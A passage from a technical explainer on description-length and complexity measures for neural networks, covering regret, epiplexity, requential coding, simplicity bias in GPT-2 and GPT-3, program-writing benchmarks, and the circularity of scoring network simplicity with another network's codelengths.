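Yang and colleagues also tested how well the regret tracks the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on one of several random subsets of 15,000 images, and varied the depth, batch size, random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation between the regret per label and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error.

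The best earlier measure in the comparison combines estimates of the information in the parameters and in the network's internal activations. Its correlations were 0.84 and 0.72, while those of an estimate based on the parameters alone were only 0.25 and 0.08. For 99 networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, the correlations with the regret were again about 0.9 or higher.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions:

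regret per label = (excess description length per label) + (test loss − training loss)

In the example, this is 1.66 = 0.76 + 0.90. The second term is the generalization gap in loss, so the regret contains the quantity it is supposed to predict. Suppose two networks have the same codelength and test loss, but one has a training loss 0.2 bits lower. Its regret per label and its gap are then both 0.2 bits higher, however complex its parameters are. The paper doesn't report how well the first term alone would have predicted the gap. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the regret measures complexity. It does show that the regret can indicate overfitting without a separate test set, because each block serves as test data before the network trains on it.

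Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret. Their training accuracy was below 25%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to excessive weight decay. The final networks predicted the training labels worse than their earlier versions had before training on those labels. A negative number cannot be an upper bound on a description length, so the theorem does not apply to such networks.

### Epiplexity

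Regret and excess description length both describe a single training run. Epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduces, describes a source of data for an observer with limited computation. Among all programs that can both sample from a distribution and compute its probabilities within T steps, let P\* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is a random dataset from the source. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P\*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average codelength of the data under P\*. Epiplexity is the structure in the data that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. A conditional version, for labels given inputs, lets the program read the inputs.

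The time limit matters for data such as the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. A short program stretches a short random seed into a long string, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But if no fast program can distinguish the output from random bits, its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

Searching through all programs is impossible, so the paper restricts the search to neural networks. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and computing the probabilities of the data afterwards takes about 2N more per token. For each compute budget, the researchers look for the network size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description.

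The simplest estimate of the network's own description length is the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The formula is the same as for the regret, but the network makes only one pass through the data, so its training loss and held-out loss are nearly equal and the generalization gap adds almost nothing to the area.

The paper gives two reasons why this estimate is not rigorous. One is that subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound. Suppose the shortest description of the data and network together is 8,000 bits long, and the shortest description of the data given the network is 3,000. The network then accounts for about 5,000 bits. But if the codes we have take 8,800 and 5,000 bits, the subtraction gives 3,800, which is too low.

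The other reason is running time. The subtraction relies on symmetry of information, the theorem that the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of one item plus that of the other given the first, up to a small term. A program of about the right length therefore exists, but it might run far longer than the time limit allows.

### A code for the network alone

Requential coding avoids both problems because it sends an actual description of a network, with a known decoding time. Qiu and colleagues describe the method in full. It uses a teacher network, which only the sender has and which normally trains on the real data, and a student network, of which both sides have identical copies. At each step:

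1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, using random numbers that both sides share.
2. The sender chooses a batch from the list by a rule that makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen batch.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on that batch.

The receiver gets the trained student without ever seeing the real data or the teacher. In the simplest version of step 2, the sender goes down the list and accepts each batch with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the two networks assign the same probability to every batch, the sender always accepts the first one, so its position in the list carries no information.

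With an efficient selection rule, a step takes about KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) bits, where Q_t is the teacher's prediction and P_t the student's. Noise therefore adds almost nothing to the code. Suppose a label is a fair coin toss and both networks predict 1 with probability 0.5. The divergence is zero, whereas a prequential code needs one bit. If the teacher has instead learned that the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and the student still predicts 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

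The expected codelength is at most

Σ [KL(Q_t ‖ P_t) + 2 log2(1 + KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)) + 5.21]

The last two terms hardly matter for batches of a million tokens. But for a 128-bit output string with one label per step, the constant alone allows for up to 667 bits, so the bound is useless for functions that small.

Sending a network this way is usually impractical because the number of candidate batches the sender must examine grows exponentially with the divergence. We can still measure the codelength by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues put the computation at 2.33 times that of ordinary training, or 1.33 times if saved copies of the teacher already exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* had estimated two to ten times, depending on how long it takes to sample from the teacher.

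Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens of text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, which was longer than the parameter file at 32 bits per parameter. The area above the final loss was also much larger than the requential codelength. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* likewise found that the area was typically several times larger, but the two estimates ranked datasets similarly, especially datasets of the same type. The area is therefore more useful for ranking similar datasets than for estimating how many bits a network has learned.

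A requential code describes the student, which only approximates a network trained on the real data. The code also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned earlier. Still, when Qiu and colleagues compared networks at the same loss, the codelength fell as the number of parameters grew by two orders of magnitude, a result that counting parameters could not give. They note that part of the decrease may come from the extra computation that larger networks use.

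### A small area can mean two things

An experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows what the area above the final loss can and cannot distinguish. It uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Language models took the initial state of a row of 64 cells as input and learned to predict its state after 48 updates. The programs for different rules are almost identical, since they need to differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule.

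Under rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, and both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss did not fall, so the outputs looked entirely random and the epiplexity was again close to zero. Only rule 54, whose patterns are complicated but partly predictable, gave a high epiplexity.

Rule 15 and rule 30 both had small areas, rule 15 because the model learned it easily and rule 30 because the model learned nothing. Using the area to measure a function's complexity therefore requires checking the final loss too. A small area with a final loss near zero means the function was easy for this learner, but if the final loss is near that of the uniform code, the area is uninformative about the function. The outputs of a fixed Boolean function contain no noise, so there is no need to subtract the final loss. Any loss that remains is structure the learner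 missed, which makes the whole prequential codelength the safer estimate of complexity.

The order of the data can also change the area. In the same paper, models were trained on chess games with either the moves or the final board position first. With the board first, the model has to work out which moves could have led to it. This order gave higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy at large computing budgets. After further training, the board-first models solved chess puzzles about as accurately as the others and were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. The extra structure helped with that task, but the paper stresses that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

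### Which feature a network uses

Marty and colleagues used the area to predict which of several features a network would rely on. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image had a digit, a colour partly correlated with the answer, and a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. The watermarks came from a set of random patterns, so a network could use them only by memorising which pattern went with which answer.

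To estimate the complexity of a feature, they trained a network on images in which they had shuffled everything except that feature, and measured the area above its final loss. The predicted total description length for N examples is

(area for the feature) + N × (loss when predicting from that feature)

Suppose predicting from colour has an area of 200 bits and a loss of 0.6 bits per label, while predicting from the digit has an area of 1,000 bits and a loss of 0.2 bits per label. Colour gives the shorter total description length until there are 2,000 examples, after which the digit does. If networks choose features as though minimising description length, they should switch from colour to digit at about 2,000 examples.

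The researchers then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much the accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first. Across all configurations, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

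The switching points also moved as predicted when the task changed. Networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less reliable. In a second set of experiments, the watermark was the most predictive feature but also the most complex, so networks relied on the digit at first and switched to the watermark as the dataset grew. Adding watermark patterns delayed this switch. More data can therefore make a network less robust if the network learns a complex cue that is absent from other data.

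These results are stronger evidence than the regret correlation, because the predictions came from networks trained on each feature separately. They show that the features a network learns quickly in isolation are also the ones it uses when several are available, at least for similar networks on this small task. The predictions assume that a network uses one feature at a time, but the real networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point.

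### Measuring compositionality

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply description lengths to a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for its inputs. A representation is compositional if it combines reusable parts, as a sentence combines words. Their definition assumes that the shortest program for a set of representations Z has four components:

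- a distribution over sentences, where a sentence is a sequence of symbols that need not belong to any human language
- the sentences W themselves, one for each input
- a function f that turns each sentence into a list of numbers
- corrections for whatever f gets wrong.

The compositionality of Z is the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The numerator is the length of all four components, and the denominator is the length of the last two. The ratio is high if the representations contain a lot of information but a simple function can produce them from the sentences.

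For example, suppose each of 10,000 scenes contains one object, whose colour and shape are each chosen at random from ten options. There are 100 combinations, so the sentences take 6.64 bits each, or about 66,400 bits in total. A compositional representation has one vector (a list of numbers) for each colour and each shape, and adds the two together. If each vector takes 1,000 bits, the function takes about 20,000 bits, and the ratio is (66,400 + 20,000) / 20,000 = 4.3. A representation with an unrelated vector for each of the 100 combinations needs a lookup table of 100,000 bits, which lowers the ratio to 1.7.

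The ratio also depends on the number of inputs. With 100,000 scenes instead of 10,000, the sentences take ten times as many bits but the function stays the same, so the two ratios rise to about 34 and 7.6. Comparing representations therefore requires using the same number of inputs for each.

Computing the ratio exactly would require a search over all possible sentences and functions. Elmoznino and colleagues outline an approximate search but leave its precise implementation to future work. They also define a version in which the language is given, such as the sentences people use to describe the scenes, so there is no need to search for W. In that version, we can get an upper bound on the denominator by adding the length of the training program to the length of a prequential code that predicts each representation from its sentence. The denominator includes the corrections as well as the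 function, so subtracting the final loss would be a mistake here.

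## Which sequences language models treat as simple

A frozen language model gives a useful estimate of complexity only if it tends to assign high probability to strings that have short programs. Goldblum and colleagues gave the first direct evidence that language models do this, in a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to score integer sequences and its GPT-2 to sample binary strings.

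### Integer sequences and GPT-3

The researchers generated sequences from formulas so that the complexity of each sequence would be known. Each formula combines the number 2 and the position i (counted from 0) using addition, multiplication and integer division, which drops the remainder. The complexity of a sequence is the smallest number of operations in any formula that produces it. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15, ... and has complexity 2.

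These formulas have no loops or conditions, so they cover far less than a general programming language. But this restriction made it possible to list every small tree and find each sequence's complexity exactly, which nobody can do for Kolmogorov complexity. Adding a constant to describe the formula language gives an upper bound on K.

GPT-3 models of several sizes, up to Davinci with 175 billion parameters, scored the sequences. Each digit was a separate token, with commas between the numbers, and each sequence stopped after 30 digits. The average log-probability fell roughly linearly as complexity increased, so the probability fell roughly exponentially. A model that gave every sequence the same probability would have produced a flat line. The larger models gave simple sequences higher probability than the smaller ones did. Later digits also took fewer bits to encode than earlier ones,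 and the number of bits fell faster in the larger models.

Cutting each sequence at 30 digits equalises the number of predictions but not the number of terms. The counting sequence, with complexity 0, fits 20 terms (0 to 19) into 30 digits, while the cubes, i × i × i, with complexity 2, fit only 12. Formulas with more multiplications tend to grow faster, which gives the model fewer terms and larger numbers. Some of the fall in probability may therefore come from the size of the numbers rather than the length of the formula. The sum also leaves out the bits for the commas, which tell a receiver where each number ends.

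*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) controls for such differences more carefully in a test of models that forecast numerical series. The test gives a model one history with two possible continuations and counts how often the model rates the simpler one as more likely. The other continuation has extra structure that takes ΔK more bits to describe. Both have the same scaling, and the extra structure has the same energy at every ΔK, so a larger ΔK means finer detail rather than larger swings. At ΔK = 0, every model picks the simpler continuation about half the time, and at a large enough ΔK all of them almost always do, so only the range in between shows which models have a stronger simplicity bias.

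### Repeating blocks and GPT-2

For GPT-2, Goldblum and colleagues used an even simpler measure. The complexity of a binary string is the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. They sampled one ten-symbol string from each of a million untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. A string's frequency fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, whereas each of the 1,024 possible strings would have appeared about 977 times if all were equally likely. The fall was steeper for trained models.

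The untrained networks could also predict the next symbol of a simple string better than chance. They must therefore do worse than chance on other strings. Over the set of all strings, each of the two possible symbols follows any given beginning equally often, so the average accuracy of any predictor is exactly 50%.

The researchers then sampled 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source:

| Source | Mean complexity |
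|---|---|
| Uniform random strings | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, untrained | 97.99 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Uniform strings average slightly less than 100 because the end of a string often matches its beginning by chance. If the last two symbols are the same as the first two, the string counts as a block of 98 symbols followed by the start of a second copy. On average, 1.64 symbols match in a uniform string and 2.00 in a string from an untrained GPT-2 Base. This difference of about a third of a symbol is highly significant (t-statistics of about −40) only because the samples are so large. Training GPT-2 Base lowered the mean by another 37, so about 99% of the total decrease came from training.

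Repetition is only one kind of simplicity, and this measure misses the others. The function that copies its first input has the maximum complexity of 128, higher than a typical random string, because no block shorter than its whole output string produces that string by repetition. A string that starts irregularly and then settles into a loop also gets a high value, so 0110 followed by 96 zeros has complexity 99. The trained models may therefore have produced more regular strings than their averages suggest. The result shows that GPT-2 tends to repeat itself, but the GPT-3 experiment is better evidence for a broader simplicity bias.

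### Architecture, training text and copying

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the architecture itself favours simple strings, because untrained networks already do. Much of that effect could arise because random parameters make each network produce one of the two tokens more often. If half the networks produced 0 with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3, a string of ten zeros would be about 14 times as likely as under the uniform distribution, even though no network had any tendency to repeat a pattern. The string 0101010101 would be less than half as likely. Comparing the frequencies of these two strings can distinguish a bias towards one token from a preference for repetition, which an average over 100-symbol strings cannot do.

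Architecture has a clearer effect on what networks learn from data. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on artificial languages defined by two rules each. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, completed 93% of ordinary prompts so that the whole string had an even number of a's. A transformer did so for 39%, while random completions would have reached 50%. Its results varied widely between its five training runs. The transformer did best on languages with matching counts or brackets. A string that follows a parity rule can therefore be simple for one architecture and not for another, even after the same training.

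The average losses on new strings were almost the same, 0.276 for the LSTM and 0.277 for the transformer. Most symbols in this language are unpredictable, and the parity rule matters mainly for deciding whether a string may end. A codelength averaged over the whole string would therefore hardly have shown that only one network had learned the rule.

The obvious explanation for the large drop in the GPT-2 averages is the training text. Web pages contain numbered lists, tables, repeated headings and familiar integer sequences, and a model lowers its training loss on each of these by predicting that the pattern continues. The training text also makes familiarity hard to separate from simplicity, because the counting sequence and the cubes have short formulas but also appear on many web pages.

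A trained model can also extend patterns it has never seen, by copying from its context. Mészáros and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Olsson and colleagues that much of this ability comes from induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. With an induction head, any repeated block takes few bits to encode from the second copy onwards, even if the block itself isn't simple. This explains the GPT-2 results well, but an induction head can't by itself produce the next cube.

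These explanations are compatible, because training rewards copying and the architecture determines how easily a network learns to copy. The evidence suggests that networks have a very weak tendency to continue patterns before training and learn a strong one during it.

### How a model switches to a pattern

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) examined how much of a pattern a model needs to see. They gave GPT-3.5 models a sequence of coin flips that repeated a short block, such as heads, tails, tails. They told the models in the prompt that the flips might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm. They then added up the probabilities of all continuations that fit the pattern. For a block of three flips and a continuation of six, only three of the 64 possible continuations fit.

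With little context, the models spread their probability widely, as they would for random flips. After more repetitions, one version of GPT-3.5 rather suddenly gave nearly all its probability to the pattern. In a related task, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence was random, for nine different patterns. It gave high probability to "random" up to some length, which differed between patterns, and then quickly changed to the opposite answer.

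They interpret the sudden change as model selection, in which the network uses only the best explanation so far rather than a weighted average of several. The evidence for this is weak, because an average can also change quickly. Suppose a Bayesian predictor considers only a fair coin and one exact pattern, with a prior probability of 2^−20 for the pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles its odds. After 16 such flips, the pattern has a probability of about 6%, and after 24, about 94%.

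In the same example, each flip takes about one bit before the switch and almost none after it. The total codelength stays close to 20 bits however long the sequence becomes, so the number of bits used before the switch measures how improbable the pattern was under the model at the start.

The prompt also influences which strings get high probability. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to simulate coin flips, its sequences had fewer long runs than real coins produce. People make the same mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy. A simple formula reproduced part of this behaviour:

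probability of tails = 2p − (share of tails in the last five flips)

Here p is the requested probability of tails, and results below 0 or above 1 are set to 0 or 1. For a fair coin, the predicted probability of tails falls to zero after five tails in a row, so a string of zeros would have an infinite codelength. The real models were less extreme because they eventually continued repeated patterns. But a prompt that mentions coin flips can still make a constant string look more complex than an irregular one, at least at first.

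At exactly 50% tails, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models mostly alternated heads and tails. Their sequences generally had low complexity by three measures, including gzip file size, but ChatGPT's sequences were more complex than chance by two of the measures. Simplicity bias in generated text therefore depends on the model version as well as the prompt.

Even the names of the symbols can affect a language model's predictions. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that, on single coin flips, Gemma, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 answered "heads" every time, while GPT-4 did so 65% of the time. The tests used temperature 0, which nearly always picks the most probable token, so these percentages don't show how far apart the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" were. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a string changes its Kolmogorov complexity by at most a small constant, but may change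 its codelength under a language model by more.

### How close this comes to Solomonoff's prior

In the GPT-3 experiment, the probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, as it does under Solomonoff's prior. Goldblum and colleagues describe the model's distribution and Solomonoff's prior as not far apart. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) develop this comparison theoretically.

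The prior predicts both a straight line on a logarithmic scale and the slope of that line. Each additional bit of program length halves the probability, but the GPT-3 experiment measured complexity in operations, so we have to convert operations to bits. With three operations and two kinds of leaves, there are 2 trees with no operations, 12 with one and 144 with two. Going from none to one multiplies the number of trees by 6, and going from six to seven multiplies it by 19.5. If all trees of the same size have codes of equal length, each extra operation in this range adds between 2.6 and 4.3 bits. A straight line with a much steeper or flatter slope would not match the prior for this formula language.

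The more serious difference is that a language model can give a simple string low probability. Solomonoff's prior never does this, because the shortest program for a string x alone gives x a probability of at least 2^−K(x). Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, explain why this argument fails for ordinary computable systems. Such a system can't run every program, so it may have no short input that produces x, even if x is very simple. A language model is such a system because it always finishes its computation.

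They measured how much this matters in four systems: a finite-state machine, economic time series, predicted RNA shapes and random polynomial curves. For each pair of outputs, they guessed that the one with the lower Lempel–Ziv complexity was more probable. The guess was right 78–82% of the time when random inputs generated the pairs. When they drew the pairs uniformly from the list of outputs, accuracy fell to 63–80% and was lowest for the finite-state machine, whose outputs they had sampled most thoroughly.

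How we choose strings therefore affects how well probability tracks complexity. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model generated the strings, so the sample contained hardly any simple strings that it gives a low probability. When we measure another network's outputs, that network determines the strings, which may well include such cases. The GPT-3 experiment used an average at each complexity level, and an average doesn't show how much the probabilities of equally simple strings differ.

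Training on different data could bring a network closer to the prior. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The paper proves that such training converges to Solomonoff's method of prediction in the limit. In its experiments, larger networks performed better, and large transformers could apply what they had learned to other tasks. No such convergence proof applies to ordinary language models, which train on human text.

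### Short programs that models miss

Some strings, such as the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, have short programs but look random to any practical predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites Yao's 1982 result that such a string passes every efficient test of randomness exactly when no efficient predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 4,000 bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most a little over 4,000 bits, but its codelength under a language model would be about a million bits. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

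Weaker generators show where the limits of a trained network differ from the limits of the architecture. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last one:

next number = (a × last number + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 0, the sequence is

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

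and then it repeats. The numbers look irregular, but they alternate between even and odd, so a predictor that detects only this saves one of the four bits per number. After 16 numbers, copying is enough to predict the rest. With a larger m, the sequence can take far too long to repeat for copying to help. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) finds that the length of this cycle largely determines how hard the sequence is for a transformer to predict. It also mentions that a generator of this type with 88 bits of internal state can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests. The cycle of such a generator can have 2^88 steps, or about 3 × 10^26.

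*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that transformers with suitable parameters can simulate linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator with a much larger internal state. The proof does not show that training on text finds those parameters. The parity code that Shaw and colleagues set by hand was another case in which training did not find a solution that the architecture allowed.

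Long computations are a different obstacle. A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't run an algorithm that needs a million steps before each new symbol, even if the algorithm is short. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as a general limit of transformers, and cite experiments in which transformers failed at simple recursive problems or learned shortcuts that generalised poorly. A model can write out intermediate steps before answering a question, but not while scoring a fixed string, because every token is already part of the string. A small example is the output of the cellular automaton rule 30, which language models treated as random.

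All these failures make the codelength too long. They can't make a complex string look simple, although memorisation can.

### Asking a model for the program

A language model that can't predict a string might still be able to write a program for it. For instance, a few lines of code can reproduce any linear congruential generator once someone has found its three constants. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, asked language models for the shortest program that prints a given sequence, and ran each program to check its output. The length of a correct program is an upper bound on K. This bound doesn't include the size of the language model, because the receiver can run the program without the model.

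One example is a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, made of an irregular list, three ranges that increase in steps of 3, 1 and 5, and a repeated piece of the list. The sequence takes 592 bits at eight bits per number, and gzip makes it longer. Arithmetic coding with a language model takes 416 bits. The model predicts well within a range, but the first number after the pattern changes takes 11 bits. A program in a small programming language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits, of which 181 are for the irregular list.

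The main tests used sequences of 128 bytes from Wikipedia, human DNA and speech recordings. They also used synthetic sequences, averaging 76 bytes, which the researchers generated with random programs in their small language. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote Python without further training. The researchers also trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs. The table shows how often the programs were correct. The last column gives the length of correct programs divided by the length of the gzip-compressed sequence.

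| Model | Text | DNA | 8-bit speech | Synthetic | Program length relative to gzip, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

A correct program can still be long. The researchers read 25 correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for each type of data. On natural data, more than 95% of the programs just reproduced the input in some form, so GPT-4o's 54% on text mostly measures how accurately it can copy 128 numbers. On synthetic data, only about 20% were copies, so the models found some of the patterns, but their programs were still longer than the gzip files on average.

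Longer sequences were much harder to write programs for. Llama 3.1 405B wrote correct programs for 47.1% of 16-byte speech sequences but only 14.2% of 128-byte ones. Gzip compressed the longer sequences better, to 62.2% of their original size compared with 96.6% for the shorter ones, because longer sequences contain more repetition.

SeqCoder's success depended on knowing what kind of program to expect. It compressed the synthetic data to 38% of its size, better than gzip or arithmetic coding with a language model, but it failed almost completely on real data. Part of its advantage came from a more efficient encoding for programs in the small language, while the Python programs were compressed with gzip. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the percentages may be out of date for newer models. The test remains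 useful because a model can't get a good score by finding a pattern that isn't in the data.

### Tests based on algorithmic probability

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the complexity of short strings with the coding theorem method, which runs a very large number of small programs and counts how often each string comes out. The block decomposition method extends these estimates to longer strings. The paper tests how well time-series models predict the last digit of "climbers", binary strings that score as simpler under these methods than under other measures. Lag-Llama was right about 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the level of guessing. On random strings, all three did about as well as guessing.

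In another test, language models received 100 short binary strings and had to give a formula that reproduces each one. Correct answers fell into three types. A "print" answer repeats the string, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones, and any other correct formula counts as real abstraction. The score gives these types weights of 1/100, 1/10 and 1 respectively, and multiplies each weight by a factor for how well the formula compresses the string.

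| Model | Print | Ordinal | Other correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0% | 14% | 6% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.008 |

The researchers conclude that language models reproduce the strings without understanding them. But the scores are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the weight given to each type of answer. Claude 3.7 answered 81% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 only 20%, but they got the same score because 6% of Claude 3.5's answers were of the preferred type.

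A print or ordinal answer is not always a failure. Printing a random string is usually the best possible answer, and listing the positions of the ones can compress a string that has few of them. For the function with eight ones among 128 outputs, eight positions of seven bits each take 56 bits, less than half the length of the string.

The paper gives the coding theorem and block decomposition methods a perfect score of 1.000 "by design". This isn't an independent result, because they are the researchers' own methods and also provide the complexity estimates used in the score. Vitányi objects to estimating K with very small Turing machines because the unknown constant is larger than the strings themselves, and that objection applies here too.

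One comparison in the paper doesn't depend on that standard. When Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added 90 integer sequences to the binary strings, the language models gave many more correct formulas that were neither prints nor lists of positions. The researchers think this is because the models had memorised links between well-known integer sequences and their formulas. If they are right, familiarity probably also explains part of the GPT-3 result, because people write most about the sequences with the shortest formulas.

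## The circularity of measuring network simplicity with a network

If language models assign short codelengths to familiar patterns as well as simple ones, those codelengths are poorly suited to testing whether another neural network is biased toward simple functions. The two networks may share a bias that has little to do with short programs, and we could mistake it for a bias toward simplicity.

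The usual test for simplicity bias has four steps:

1. Draw random parameters for a network and write its function as an output string.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Use the fraction of draws that produce a function f as an estimate of its probability P(f).
4. Plot log P(f) against an estimate of the complexity of f.

If the probabilities fall as complexity rises, the network favours simple functions. Everything depends on where the complexity estimate in step 4 comes from.

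### The standard experiment

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran the best-known version of this test in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. They estimated the complexity of an n-bit output string x from Lempel–Ziv phrases:

K̃(x) = log2(n) × (phrases in x + phrases in x read backwards) / 2

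Constant strings are an exception and get the value log2(n), which is 7 for 128 bits.

In a sample of 10^10 draws, the r-th most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most frequent function appears in about 1.1% of draws. The researchers extrapolate that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. In a plot of probability against Lempel–Ziv complexity, based on 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low complexity.

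The plot covers only a small part of that range. A function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimated probability of 10^−8 even if its true probability is far lower, so the researchers removed such functions. If the formula holds, only about 1.1 million functions have a probability of at least 10^−8, and together they account for about 16% of the draws.

The result looked similar when Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted the operations in a simplified logical expression for each function instead of Lempel–Ziv phrases. They also tested a larger, four-layer image network, using the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For this network, they measured complexity as the fraction of images with a nearby input that gets a different label, and this measure also correlated strongly with probability.

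Strings with few ones or few zeros are easy to compress, so a preference for them could explain part of this. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) therefore compares only functions with the same number of ones, using a network without hidden layers. Among functions with 64 ones, those with lower Lempel–Ziv complexity still tended to be more probable.

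These experiments could not change the simplicity bias much, so they left open whether it is what makes networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias more by using ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, in which the bias weakens as the random parameters get larger. When the parameters had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. There are far more complex functions than simple ones, so each simple function must have been much more probable than each complex one. When the standard deviation was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most draws gave complex functions.

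The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on those 64. The networks with larger initial parameters made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs when the target function was simple. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the other networks most often learned simpler ones. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

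### A source measured by its own probabilities

Suppose we replace the Lempel–Ziv estimate with the codelength −log2 Q(f) under a neural predictor Q. If Q equals P, the plot shows log2 P(f) against −log2 P(f), so every point lies on a line with slope −1, whatever P is.

For example, take a source that produces 011 with probability 1/2 and each of the other seven three-bit strings with probability 1/14:

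| String | Probability | Codelength under the source itself |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 1/2 | 1.00 bits |
| 000 | 1/14 | 3.81 bits |
| Each of the other six | 1/14 | 3.81 bits |

The plot is a perfect line, and 011 appears much simpler than 000. But we chose 011 arbitrarily. If we had given probability 1/2 to 000 or 101 instead, the plot would look the same except for the labels on the points.

We could do the same to a real network by randomly shuffling its 2^128 probabilities among the functions. The most frequent functions would then almost certainly look like noise, and the plot against Lempel–Ziv complexity would show no relationship. But the plot against the source's own codelengths would stay the same, and so would the average codelength. For a source that follows 1/(88.7 r), that average is about 70 bits. It is far below the uniform code's 128 bits entirely because the probabilities are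 so unequal.

Comparing the outputs with random strings does not solve the problem. In the three-bit example, the source's own strings take 2.40 bits on average and uniformly random strings take 3.46. If we measure with a source's own probabilities, its strings take fewer bits on average than uniformly random strings whenever the source is not uniform.

The two networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiment would also have given the same perfectly straight line, which would have hidden the difference in simplicity bias that the Lempel–Ziv measure revealed. One network had a weaker bias than the other, and this difference matched how well they generalised.

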